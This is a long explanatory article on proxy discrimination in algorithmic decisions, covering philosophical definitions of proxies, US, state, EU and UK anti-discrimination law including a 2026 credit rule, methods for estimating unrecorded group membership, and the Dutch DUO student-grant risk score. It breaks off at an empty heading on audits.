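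Johnson borrows from a theory in the philosophy of mind on which the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. According to a talk abstract on York University's news site, YFile, she thinks that theories requiring an intention demand too much thought from decision-makers, and that theories requiring only a correlation demand too little. The talk's title, "Proxies Aren't Intentional, They're Intentional", uses the word in two senses. Philosophers also call a mental state intentional when it is about something, and Johnson thinks a feature can be about race even if nobody means it to be.

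The support group is the difficult case for this account. People with a genetic disease and their families would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them. No history of discrimination explains who joins, so the account does not count membership as a proxy, even though membership reveals the information the insurer is not allowed to ask for.

Under this account, the answer for the two-area lender is the same in Case 1 and Case 2. If landlords once kept group A out of South, the postcode is a proxy in both cases, even though living in North raises the risk of default in Case 2. If members of group A settled in North because their grandparents found work at its port, the postcode is not a proxy in either case. The lender could not tell from its table which history is true.

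### Features chosen on purpose

The US Supreme Court took the intentional view in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men, largely because the armed forces excluded women from most positions. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. On this view, veteran status is a proxy for sex only if someone chose it for that purpose.

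The rule covers what lawyers call *masking*. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) gives the example of a company that wants to reject applicants of a certain ethnicity, notices that postal codes correlate with it, and rejects by postal code instead. The article says that accidental discrimination by proxy is probably more common than masking.

The rule covers almost no accidental proxies. Neither the insurer in the support group case nor the bank in the redlining case meant to target a protected group, so neither used a proxy under it. Hellman concludes that machine learning would involve almost no proxies on this view, since a training algorithm has no motives and developers seldom instruct it to find a stand-in for race.

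*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* gives a lending example. A bank's model predicts that divorced people default more often, but the law forbids refusing loans because of marital status. The bank also has data on changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Under a rule based on intent, it may use both as long as it doesn't mean to exclude divorced people. Under the statistical account, the two columns are proxies if they predict default only because they reveal divorce, whatever the bank meant.

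The first-generation preference raises the opposite difficulty. The college chose the feature for its link with race, so it is using a proxy if intention is enough to make one. US law is unsettled here. *Feeney* made intention necessary, but that does not make it sufficient. Under the Attorney General's 2025 guidance, deliberate use of such criteria is unlawful. Many people who would condemn masking see nothing wrong with the college's preference, even though both involve choosing a neutral feature for its racial effect.

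### Features that change the model's output

A disparity between groups is not enough to identify which part of a model produced it. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, therefore examine whether the model uses the proxy, since the cause matters both for legal claims and for repairing the model. Their definition of proxy use requires that the feature and the protected attribute each predict the other, and that changing the feature alone changes the output for at least one combination of inputs.

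Another definition, by Kilbertus and colleagues, lets the other inputs change too. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* states it as a condition for a predictor Ŷ to be free of proxy discrimination through a proxy *P*:

P(Ŷ | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(Ŷ | do(*P* = *p*′)) for all values *p* and *p*′

The expression do(*P* = *p*) means setting the proxy to *p*, as opposed to observing people who already have that value. For example, if everyone's first name were changed to a woman's name, the distribution of predictions should stay the same.

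The two definitions can give different results for a constructed feature. Suppose a lender's model receives an area's default rate but not its postcode. Changing the postcode while holding the default rate fixed does not change the prediction, so the test that fixes the other inputs detects no use of postcode. If the default rate can change along with the postcode, the prediction changes and the second test detects the use. The second test is more informative for anyone who builds features from a sensitive column and then deletes the column.

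Tschantz shows why a criterion that requires only association and use is too broad. The *sickle haemoglobin allele* is a genetic variant that causes sickle cell anaemia and is more common in some racial groups than in others. A model that predicts the disease from a test for the allele uses a feature associated with race, but calling this race discrimination would be odd. Prince and Schwarcz's test gives the right result here, because the allele would still predict the disease in a model that included race.

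Kilbertus and colleagues make a different mistake by requiring the protected attribute to cause the proxy, which excludes proxies that only share a cause with the attribute. In Tschantz's counterexample, an employer that wants to avoid workers with expensive healthcare asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. The question is plainly a proxy for healthcare costs, although willingness and low costs don't cause each other and both result from good health.

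Tschantz concludes that no single definition is right. He treats proxy discrimination as a matter of degree that grows with the number and strength of these relationships: the feature reveals the attribute, the model uses the feature, the decisions differ between groups, the use of the feature causes that difference, and the model uses the feature because it reveals the attribute. He warns that research that tries to define and eliminate proxy discrimination precisely must either adopt an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification.

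### What discrimination is, and why some attributes are protected

Hellman thinks the search for a single definition of "proxy" is misguided because, as descriptions, all three of her accounts match some way people use the word, and no fact about the word can decide between them. She argues that when readers consider the support group, they ask whether the insurer should be treated as if it had used genetic information directly, which is a question about what ought to happen. In this sense, a proxy is a feature that we should treat as if it were the protected attribute. Using a proxy isn't necessarily wrong, since the law sometimes permits even direct use of a protected attribute, but it must meet the same burden of justification as direct use.

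The meaning of "proxy" also varies with the activity. If Sarah can't attend a club meeting and signs a form letting Paul vote for her, Paul is her proxy whether or not they have ever agreed. If the club's president had chosen Paul without asking her, he would not be her proxy in any sense worth respecting, because a vote should express the voter's own choice. Hellman infers that we can't say what a proxy is in discrimination without a view of what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes.

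There are two main views of what discrimination is. Suppose Jack sincerely rejects race as a consideration but unconsciously rates Jamal, who is Black, below Jane, who is white, and hires Jane. Jack did not discriminate by race on the *reasons view*, because race was not a reason he recognised. He did on the *causes view*, because Jamal's race caused the lower rating. Someone who holds the reasons view can accept only the intentional account of proxies, and so will find almost no proxies in machine learning. The causes view is compatible with all three accounts.

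The other question, why certain attributes are protected, has many more possible answers. Hellman answers that treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than treating them differently by, say, the first letter of their surname. On her account, a feature is a proxy if the protected attribute is among the causes of the decision and using the feature expresses something similar to using the attribute itself. She applies this to a hiring model that marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Attendance at a women's college is a proxy for sex because excluding those graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. First-generation status is not a proxy for race, even when a college uses it because of its racial effect. Zip codes are a less clear case, but they plausibly qualify because so many people associate exclusion by neighbourhood with race.

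Johnson could reply that a descriptive answer is still possible. She uses moral intuitions as evidence, assuming that a case that feels dubious probably involves a real connection to a protected class. Hellman objects that these intuitions may already reflect whether we ought to treat the feature like the attribute. The objection is fair but, as Hellman acknowledges, it doesn't rule out a descriptive answer.

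*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, supports Hellman's general approach. It argues that what counts as a racial proxy is a normative and political question that econometric methods can't answer, and that developers now make the kind of decisions judges once made.

The causes view has its own problem if, as some philosophers hold, living in a segregated area or having a lower income is part of what it is to be Black in a society rather than an effect of it. Ordinary causal models assume that one can change one variable without altering the mechanisms behind the others, which is impossible on this understanding of race. *Modeling Discrimination* argues that existing proposals for rescuing causal definitions don't solve this problem. Hellman's approach partly avoids it. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, it doesn't matter whether wheelchair use is a proxy for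 disability or part of it, because the refusal imposes the same burden either way.

Her test of what a feature expresses seems weakest for the most worrying uses of machine learning. Most people understand what it means to turn away graduates of a women's college, but hardly anyone could say what a combination of 400 weakly correlated columns expresses, even if it identifies women more reliably. If the test depends on public meaning, a lender could pass it by using proxies that nobody understands.

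### Accurate features that disadvantage a group

Suppose the lender's data are sound and the postcode improves its predictions. The usual argument for using it begins with the point that banks have a legitimate interest in whether borrowers will repay, and have to infer this from what they can observe in advance. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who note that relevant criteria can "also happen to serve as reliable proxies for class membership". Withholding such criteria makes decisions less accurate for everyone.

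Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, doubts that protected attributes should have special status. Lists of these attributes show which groups have suffered discrimination, but not why it was wrong. Many disadvantages come from unlisted traits, such as social background. Ignoring a protected attribute can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. For example, women on average cause fewer traffic accidents than men, but pay the same for insurance where insurers must ignore sex.

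Hinsch's alternative test of a fair procedure is equal predictive value. Among people the model predicts will default, the same share should actually default in every group, so that no group faces a higher risk of mistaken refusal. On this test, any statistically relevant feature is acceptable, whether or not it causes the outcome.

For the two-area lender, refusing everyone in North passes the test in Case 2, since 86% of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid. The same policy fails in Case 1, where 80% of those refused in group A would have repaid, compared with 90% in group B. So the members of group B have the complaint, because the postcode makes them look riskier than they are. Adding the group column would correct the error, giving everyone in group A a score of 20% and everyone in group B a score of 10%. With a cutoff of 15%, the lender would then refuse all of group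 A and nobody in group B.

Hinsch thinks a fair procedure with equal predictive value can still be unjust if it places disproportionate burdens on individuals or fits badly with a just distribution of benefits across society. Rejection by a biased employer burdens a woman more when nearly all other employers would reject her too, because she can't simply apply elsewhere. Similarly, an area default rate does more harm as a feature if every lender buys it from the same supplier than if only one lender uses it.

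The case against accurate proxies rests on the purpose of anti-discrimination law, which forbids the use of race and sex even when they are informative. A proxy's accuracy therefore can't by itself excuse its use. Tschantz collects two versions of this argument. The argument from method is that a company shouldn't do indirectly what it may not do directly, which fits Case 1, where the postcode is useful only because it reveals the group. The argument from outcomes is that a proxy can produce exactly the result the law was meant to prevent. It also applies to Case 2, where the same people lose their loans.

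Prince and Schwarcz list the aims that proxies can defeat: sharing risks across society, undoing past discrimination, preventing stereotyping, and not discouraging valuable behaviour. The last aim explains part of what is wrong in the support group case. If joining a group raises the price of life insurance, some patients will not join. Kassam and Marino (2022) also emphasise effects in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, drawing on theories that treat racism as a feature of social structures. Under these theories, a model can be wrongful even if it has no information about race.

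The legal scholars Alexander and Cole, whom Tschantz discusses, are less sure that covert proxies are wrong. In their view, the law bans even rational discrimination partly because openly sorting people by race reinforces hostile attitudes, which a proxy that nobody has noticed doesn't do. They hesitate to condemn such a proxy while everyone is unaware of it, though they admit that rewarding ignorance is uncomfortable. They add that once a decision-maker learns why the feature works, continuing to use it is hard to distinguish morally from having chosen it for that reason. A lender in Case 1 could learn this from a single regression that includes the group column.

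## What anti-discrimination law requires of a model's inputs

Whether the lender in Case 1 breaks the law depends on where it operates and what the loan is for. Since July 2026, compliance with federal credit rules in the United States has depended on why a lender uses the postcode. If the loan is a mortgage, the effect on group A can be enough to break the law. Courts in the European Union and the United Kingdom also consider how closely the feature is tied to the protected attribute, which helps determine whether the lender may justify using it at all.

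### The 2026 rule on credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other listed attributes. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules under the Act, known as Regulation B. From 1977 these rules recognised an *effects test*, the credit-law name for disparate impact, under which a lender could be liable without intending to discriminate. The lender could defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means.

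The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, abolished the effects test. Under the new official comment 6(a)-2, the Act covers a neutral feature only when it stands in for a protected characteristic and someone has "designed or applied" it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. This is close to the intentional account of proxies.

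A lender that trains a model on fifty columns and finds that the model relies heavily on postcode has therefore not broken the rule in either Case 1 or Case 2. A lender does break the rule if it picks postcode in order to keep group A out, or if it inherited the column innocently but keeps it for that purpose, because the comment covers criteria "applied" with such an intention as well as those designed with it.

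Case 1 is harder to judge if the lender runs the regression, learns that postcode predicts default only through group membership, and keeps using it. Under the *Feeney* decision, knowing about an effect is different from wanting it, so knowledge alone is probably not enough for liability. But a plaintiff would certainly offer that knowledge as evidence, which gives lenders a reason not to run the regression. Some lenders' representatives asked the CFPB to state that statistical gaps alone cannot prove intent, and the agency left that question to the courts. Others asked it to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own decisions. The agency declined because it considered such guidance too detailed for a regulation.

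A credit score may not use protected attributes themselves as inputs, with one exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use age if it does not count old age against an applicant.

### Whether the Credit Act covers effects

The CFPB's argument starts from *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 Supreme Court decision that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Court looked for wording about the consequences of an action as well as the state of mind behind it, and found it in the provision that makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling, because of race. The main employment statute has a similar phrase, "otherwise adversely affect". The CFPB points out that the credit statute has no similar wording. Its exceptions, such as the one for age in credit scoring, excuse only conduct that would otherwise be direct discrimination,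 so the agency sees no sign in them that Congress was thinking about effects.

Opponents dispute this reading of "on the basis of." The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact in employment law. Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it rewrote the Credit Act in 1976, since a Senate report cited the case and told courts they were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. In 1995 and 1997, Congress also rejected bills that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination.

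The agency responds that *Griggs* used "because of" and "on the basis of" without apparent distinction, and that a committee report is not a statute. On Congress's later silence, it contrasts the Credit Act with the Fair Housing Act. Before Congress amended the Fair Housing Act, nine federal appeals courts had agreed that it covers discriminatory effects. Only four had addressed the question under the Credit Act, of which two assumed the answer without deciding it and two discussed it only briefly.

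The critics' best point is a different provision of the Fair Housing Act, section 805, which deals with home loans.

 

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination "because of" race and other attributes. Its wording is much like that of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and doesn't mention effects, but the Supreme Court held that it covers them. The CFPB attributes this ruling partly to a neighbouring exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. That explanation is weakened by the fact that Congress added the exemption well after it wrote the prohibition, as the agency concedes in a footnote.

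Plaintiffs in two lawsuits have asked federal courts to strike the rule down. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026, together with a Californian non-profit and two fair-lending consultancies that say they have lost work as lenders cut back their compliance programmes. These plaintiffs also object to the procedure, including its 32-day comment period. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case is pending, and written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027. The blog says the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

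The National Urban League (a civil rights organisation) and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on 29 October in the federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The rule stays in force unless a court sets it aside. A private plaintiff can still bring an effects claim under the Credit Act, but would have to persuade the court that the agency has misread the statute.

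### Home loans and jobs

The Fair Housing Act still supports disparate-impact claims. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home and loans secured by one, such as second mortgages. The Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, family status and disability, but not age or marital status.

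In a typical case, the challenger shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, and the lender shows that the practice serves a valid interest. The challenger can still win by identifying a less discriminatory way to serve that interest. The same postcode column could be safe from an effects claim under the CFPB's rule in a lender's car-loan model but open to challenge in its mortgage model.

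The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on disparate impact. NCLC argues that claims would survive the repeal because they rest on the Fair Housing Act and the Supreme Court's reading of it. Disparate-impact claims against hiring models are even more secure, because Congress wrote the burdens of proof into employment law in 1991 and an agency can't repeal a statute.

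### Five states

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, claims based on discriminatory effects now depend largely on state law. States differ in what they regulate and in what they count as a proxy.

New Jersey adopted a general disparate-impact rule on 15 December 2025, covering employment, housing, home lending, public accommodations and contracting. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block it on 3 September 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the association's critical account of the rule. According to the association, a challenger may rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants and need not show that the gap is large or statistically significant. The association also says that, in housing and home lending, the rule requires the business to prove that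 no less discriminatory alternative existed, while federal law puts that burden on the challenger.

The point about census figures would matter a good deal for the lender with two areas. The lender doesn't record anyone's group, but a challenger could get the group make-up of North and South from public data. The association says that the surest way to avoid liability is to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids. It asks the court to hold that the rule violates equal protection and that federal law overrides it. No judge had ruled when Romero reported on the case.

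California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act". The definition does not require intent. The regulations also make evidence that an employer tested its system for bias, or failed to, relevant to a claim or a defence. This gives employers a reason to run the kind of test that the federal credit rule gives lenders a reason to avoid.

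Colorado regulates proxies most explicitly in insurance. A 2021 statute covers external consumer data, and the algorithms that use them, when the data correlate with a protected attribute and their use leads to disproportionately negative outcomes for the group that exceed what the link with losses and costs can reasonably explain. An insurer can therefore keep a correlated feature if the higher prices match higher claims. In 2024 the state also passed a broader law on AI in high-stakes decisions, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect.

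New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break the state's own fair lending law, NCLC reports. In 2024 the regulator also issued guidance that insurers should check whether outside data or a model produces disproportionate adverse effects, then whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

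NCLC describes Massachusetts as one of the states with strong statutory schemes, and the state's attorney general has challenged individual model inputs, as in the Earnest settlement on student lending.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU directives forbid discrimination by race or sex in the supply of goods and services, including credit. For religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, they forbid it only in employment and related matters, though many member states go further. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers most protected attributes in both employment and services.

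With narrow exceptions, most importantly for age, a business can't defend direct discrimination by showing that it was accurate or profitable. The EU's highest court applied this strictly to insurance in *Test-Achats* (2011), striking down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices where statistics supported the difference.

An organisation can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary to reach it. British law describes this as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

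Neither direct nor indirect discrimination requires an intention to harm. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James, aged 61, had to pay and his wife did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council meant well. In *Essop* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants passed a promotion test less often than others, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that people claiming indirect discrimination don't have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group. This is relevant to machine learning, where it is often unclear why a model disadvantages a group.

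In 2018 a Finnish tribunal found that a lender had discriminated against a man by refusing him credit for an online purchase. The lender relied on a score based on his sex, age, first language and place of residence, and did not look at his own finances. Women and Swedish speakers scored higher than men and Finnish speakers. The tribunal threatened the company with a fine of €100,000 if it continued the practice. Sex and language were columns in the model, so the tribunal did not have to decide how the law treats a model that uses only proxies for them.

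### When using a proxy is direct discrimination

In *Dekker* (1990), the EU court's leading case on that question, an employer turned down a pregnant applicant because of what her maternity leave would cost. The court held that this was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant, and that the cost could not justify it.

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that a model's decision can be direct discrimination if it is based on a feature inextricably linked to a protected attribute, even if the attribute itself is not in the table. In that case, the model builder can no longer defend using the feature on the grounds that it improves predictions.

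The court in *Dekker* reasoned that everyone refused for pregnancy was a woman. Most women are not pregnant at any given time, but a low overall correlation with sex is no defence, because the test is the make-up of the people the feature picks out. A flag for graduates of a women's college would look much the same, but a postcode would not. Only 2,400 of the 4,000 applicants in North belong to group B, so on this reasoning refusing everyone there can't be direct discrimination.

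British courts have required a proxy to match a protected characteristic exactly before treating its use as direct discrimination. In *Lee v Ashers* (2018), a bakery refused to ice a cake with a message supporting gay marriage. The UK Supreme Court held that this was not direct discrimination by sexual orientation, because people of any orientation may support gay marriage. It is unclear how a court would treat many weak columns that together identify a person's sex correctly 98% of the time. If the match must be exact, any discrimination by such a model is always indirect, but it could be direct if a court asks whether the model in practice sorts people by sex. The law may not set a percentage threshold, as the subtitle of Weerts and colleagues' paper, *Or Why the Law is not a Decision Tree*, suggests.

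Using a loose proxy can also be direct discrimination if it is used because of the group. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company hung meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere, because it expected tampering. The EU court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it had. If not, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and wasn't Roma, but the court held that the law protected her too. On that view, the 2,400 members of group B refused in North might also have a claim.

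In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the court rejected a claim of ethnic discrimination against a Danish car-finance company that asked customers born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries for extra proof of identity. It held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, and that a rule affecting people from so many places did not disadvantage any particular ethnic group. Under this reasoning, using a strong statistical proxy for membership of some minority may not count as ethnic discrimination.

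Suppose refusing everyone in North is challenged as indirect discrimination and the lender has to justify it. Avoiding loan losses is a legitimate aim. In Case 2 the postcode measures a real difference in risk, but 86% of the people refused would have repaid, and the lender would have to explain why it couldn't use applicants' own repayment records instead. Its position is worse in Case 1, because the postcode adds only a guess at group membership.

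### Sensitive data for finding bias

A lender can't easily defend a feature without knowing whom it disadvantages, but European data protection law restricts recording ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The restriction doesn't cover sex or age, so the difficulty is greatest for ethnicity.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include credit scoring of individuals and recruitment tools but not car insurance pricing. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, not pass them on, delete them once the bias is corrected, and record why they were needed.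 The exception does not allow a lender to use ethnicity as a criterion for granting a loan.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would move the exception to a new article and extend it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. It would also delay the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026. Anyone relying on the exception should look up the article in the current consolidated text. In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 separately permits some processing of ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation data to monitor equality of treatment.

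### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Does intent matter? | Is a justification open? | What a model builder must show about a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law under the 2026 rule | Yes | Not for intentional discrimination | Nobody chose or kept it because of its link with a protected group |
| US Fair Housing Act (home loans) | Not for disparate impact | Yes | It serves a valid interest; the challenger may then propose a less discriminatory alternative |
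| New Jersey (housing and home lending) | No | Yes | It serves a legitimate need and, on the Mortgage Bankers Association's account, no less discriminatory alternative exists |
| California (employment) | No | Yes | It is related to the job and necessary for the business; bias testing counts as evidence |
| Colorado (insurance, external data) | No | Yes, through losses and costs | Worse outcomes for a group stay within what losses and costs account for |
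| New York (insurance guidance) | No | Yes | There is a fair explanation for unequal effects, and the insurer has looked for an alternative |
| EU and UK, direct discrimination | No, but choosing a loose proxy because of the group can make its use direct | Only in narrow exceptions, mainly for age | It is neither the protected attribute nor inseparable from it |
| EU and UK, indirect discrimination | No | Yes | It serves a legitimate aim, works, and is no more unequal than necessary |

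## Testing when group membership is not recorded

The lender with two areas doesn't record group membership, so it can't run the regression that separates Case 1 from Case 2 or calculate how often it refuses each group. Many organisations also lack this data because the law restricts what they may record, they never asked, or people preferred not to say. Legal permission to use ethnicity data to find bias doesn't help an organisation that has none.

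There are several ways to fill the gap, and each brings its own errors.

| Method | What the tester gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people | Each respondent's own answer | People who don't reply may differ from those who do |
| Match records with an official source | Labels for some people, or totals for whole groups | Slow, and limited to the source's categories |
| Estimate from surname and address | A probability for each person | Errors that depend on where people live |
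| Use the area's composition | The same figure for everyone in an area | Compares areas instead of people |
| Search for disadvantaged clusters | Sets of similar people with bad outcomes | No link to a protected group without outside data |

### Asking people or matching records

The most direct method is to ask people which group they belong to. Elzayn, Black and colleagues report in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* that Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed in 2022, as part of settling a US housing lawsuit, to measure racial gaps in who sees its adverts. Meta then worked with the survey company YouGov, which asks users for their race outside Facebook and uses cryptography to protect the answers.

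Surveys have to be large. If 100 members of group A reply and the lender refused 20 of them, its true refusal rate for the group could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Refused applicants may also be less willing to reply. If they reply half as often as approved ones, a true refusal rate of 33% looks like 20% in the survey.

Matching people to existing records that include group membership avoids the need for replies. The US tax agency doesn't collect race, so researchers checking whether it audited some groups more than others matched taxpayers to public voter registration records that do include it. This gave them race labels for some taxpayers, though people who register to vote may differ from those who don't. A national statistics office can sometimes do better because it has birthplace records for nearly everyone. It can return group totals without disclosing anything about individuals,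 as happened in the Dutch student-grant case below.

### Estimating group from surname and address

US companies and agencies often estimate race with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which health researchers published in 2009. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, and then adjusts that share according to where members of each group live. The adjustment is Bayes' rule:

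P(A | surname, area) = P(A | surname) × P(area | A) / [P(A | surname) × P(area | A) + P(B | surname) × P(area | B)]

Suppose 30% of the lender's applicants with a certain surname are in group A. Across all applicants, 80% of group A and 30% of group B live in North. For someone in North with this surname, the term for group A is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the term for group B is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The estimated probability that this person is in group A is 0.24 / 0.45, or 53%. For someone in South with the same surname, the terms are 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which gives 11%.

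The address matters less when the surname is more distinctive. If 90% of people with a surname are in group A, the estimated probability that someone with that surname is in group A is 96% in North and 72% in South. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so their estimates depend heavily on address.

The formula assumes that members of a group who have a particular surname live in the same places as the rest of the group. This can easily be false. Suppose the members of group A with the 30% surname mostly got it by marrying into group B, and live where group B lives. Then in both areas, 30% of the people with that surname are in group A, so the estimates of 53% and 11% are badly wrong. Adoption and old surname lists also cause errors.

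### How estimates distort a measured gap

The crudest way to use the probabilities is to put everyone in their most likely group. If the lender knows only the area, group A's share is 40% in North and 6.7% in South, so this rule puts everyone in group B. If the lender also knows surnames, the rule puts everyone in North with the 30% surname in group A, although 47% of them are in group B.

Keeping the probabilities is better, and there are two common ways to do it. A *weighted average* counts each applicant in North as 0.4 of a member of group A and 0.6 of a member of group B. A *regression* fits a straight line relating the outcome to the estimated probability, and takes the difference between a probability of 0 and a probability of 1 as the gap. Using only areas, the lender would get these gaps in default rates, in percentage points:

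| | True gap between A and B | Weighted average | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 (default depends on group) | 10 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Case 2 (default depends on area) | 3 | 3 | 18 |

In Case 1 the weighted average misses most of the gap because it assigns both groups in North the same 14% default rate, when the true rates are 20% and 10%. In Case 2 the regression attributes the whole difference between the areas to the difference between the groups. The default rate is 6 percentage points higher in North, where group A's share is 33 points higher, so the regression line implies an 18-point gap between an area with no members of group A and an area made up entirely of group A.

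Elzayn and colleagues give exact expressions for both errors. Let *f* be the outcome, *G* be 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else, and *b* be the estimated probability that *G* is 1. In a large sample:

weighted average = true gap − E[Cov(*f*, *G* | *b*)] / Var(*G*)

regression = true gap + E[Cov(*f*, *b* | *G*)] / Var(*b*)

The first covariance measures whether actual members of group A have higher outcomes than other people with the same estimated probability. The second measures whether, within each actual group, people with higher estimated probabilities have higher outcomes. If both are positive or both are negative on average, the true gap lies between the two estimates, and the sign determines which estimate is higher. If the signs differ, both estimates can be wrong in the same direction and fail to bound the true gap.

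A tester can check the signs on a small subset of people whose group is known from a survey or matched records. In tests on voter records and on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, this method gave bounds up to 5.5 times tighter than an earlier one. The bounds can still be too wide to be useful. For example, a lender in Case 2 that knows only people's areas would learn that the gap is between 3 and 18 points. Adding surnames narrows the range because more accurate group probabilities shrink both errors.

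### Testing a postcode against labels made from postcodes

Estimated labels are least reliable for testing features based on location. Suppose the lender tests how well its target-encoded postcode predicts group membership. Measured against applicants' actual groups, the AUC is 0.75. If the lender instead labels everyone in North as group A and everyone in South as group B, the AUC is 1, because the feature and the label both encode only the area.

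Prince and Schwarcz's test fails because of the same circularity, since it needs group membership as a column in the model. If the lender has only area-based estimates, adding them duplicates the postcode feature, so the regression can't be used to distinguish Case 1 from Case 2. Adding surnames to the estimate helps, but any error in the address part is still correlated with the postcode feature.

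The best solution is to test location features only on people whose group is known. If that isn't possible, a lender can estimate group from surnames alone. These labels contain more mistakes than labels that also use location, but the mistakes are less likely to follow postcode boundaries. Mistakes that do follow them have less effect on tests of features such as debt-to-income, though incomes also differ between areas.

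Inferring group membership from an area's demographic composition is BISG without the surnames, so it has the same problem more severely. Because area data are easy to obtain, Britain's financial regulator used them for car insurance, and the first official investigation of the Dutch student grants relied on them.

### The Dutch student-grant score

Dutch students get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. The difference is now about €2,300 a year, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. In 2009, press reports said that some students were claiming the larger grant while living at home. The minister told the Dutch lower house that DUO, the agency that pays the grants, then developed a risk score with municipalities and welfare investigators. DUO used the score from 2012 until June 2023.

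The score ran from 0 to 180 and used three features: type of education, age, and the distance between the student's and the parents' registered addresses. Staff had set the numbers by hand:

risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for universities. Points ranged from 120, for students aged 15 to 18 in the same postcode as their parents, to 5, for students aged 25 or over who lived more than 50 km away. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for some combinations of a student's current age and their age when they registered as living away. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. If DUO didn't know the parents' address, the student scored 0 and went into an "unknown" category.

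A 22-year-old who lived 3 km from her parents therefore scored 78 (high risk) if she studied at the lowest vocational level and 52 (medium risk) if she studied at a university.

DUO staff went through the list, starting with the highest scores, and chose by hand whom to check. Their instructions were to skip student houses and care institutions and to consider factors such as floor space per resident and whether the student lived with relatives. A contractor then visited the address or questioned neighbours. If DUO decided the student didn't live there, it reclaimed the extra money and could add a fine.

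In June 2023, journalists from the broadcaster NOS, the investigative website Investico and other outlets reported that these checks fell mostly on students with a migration background. They had spoken to 32 lawyers about cases from the previous ten years, according to Dutch News' *Privacy watchdog investigates alleged student finance body bias* (2023), and 367 of the lawyers' 376 clients had a migration background. Lawyers see only students who contest a decision, so this figure couldn't establish who DUO had checked, but it was a good reason to investigate.

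DUO had earlier reasons to check for indirect discrimination. The consultancy PwC found that it was known by 2010 that staff mostly picked vocational students with a "non-Dutch-sounding last name" for visits, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. In 2019, after a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked whether the score discriminated directly and concluded that it didn't, but it seems not to have checked for indirect discrimination.

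### The audits

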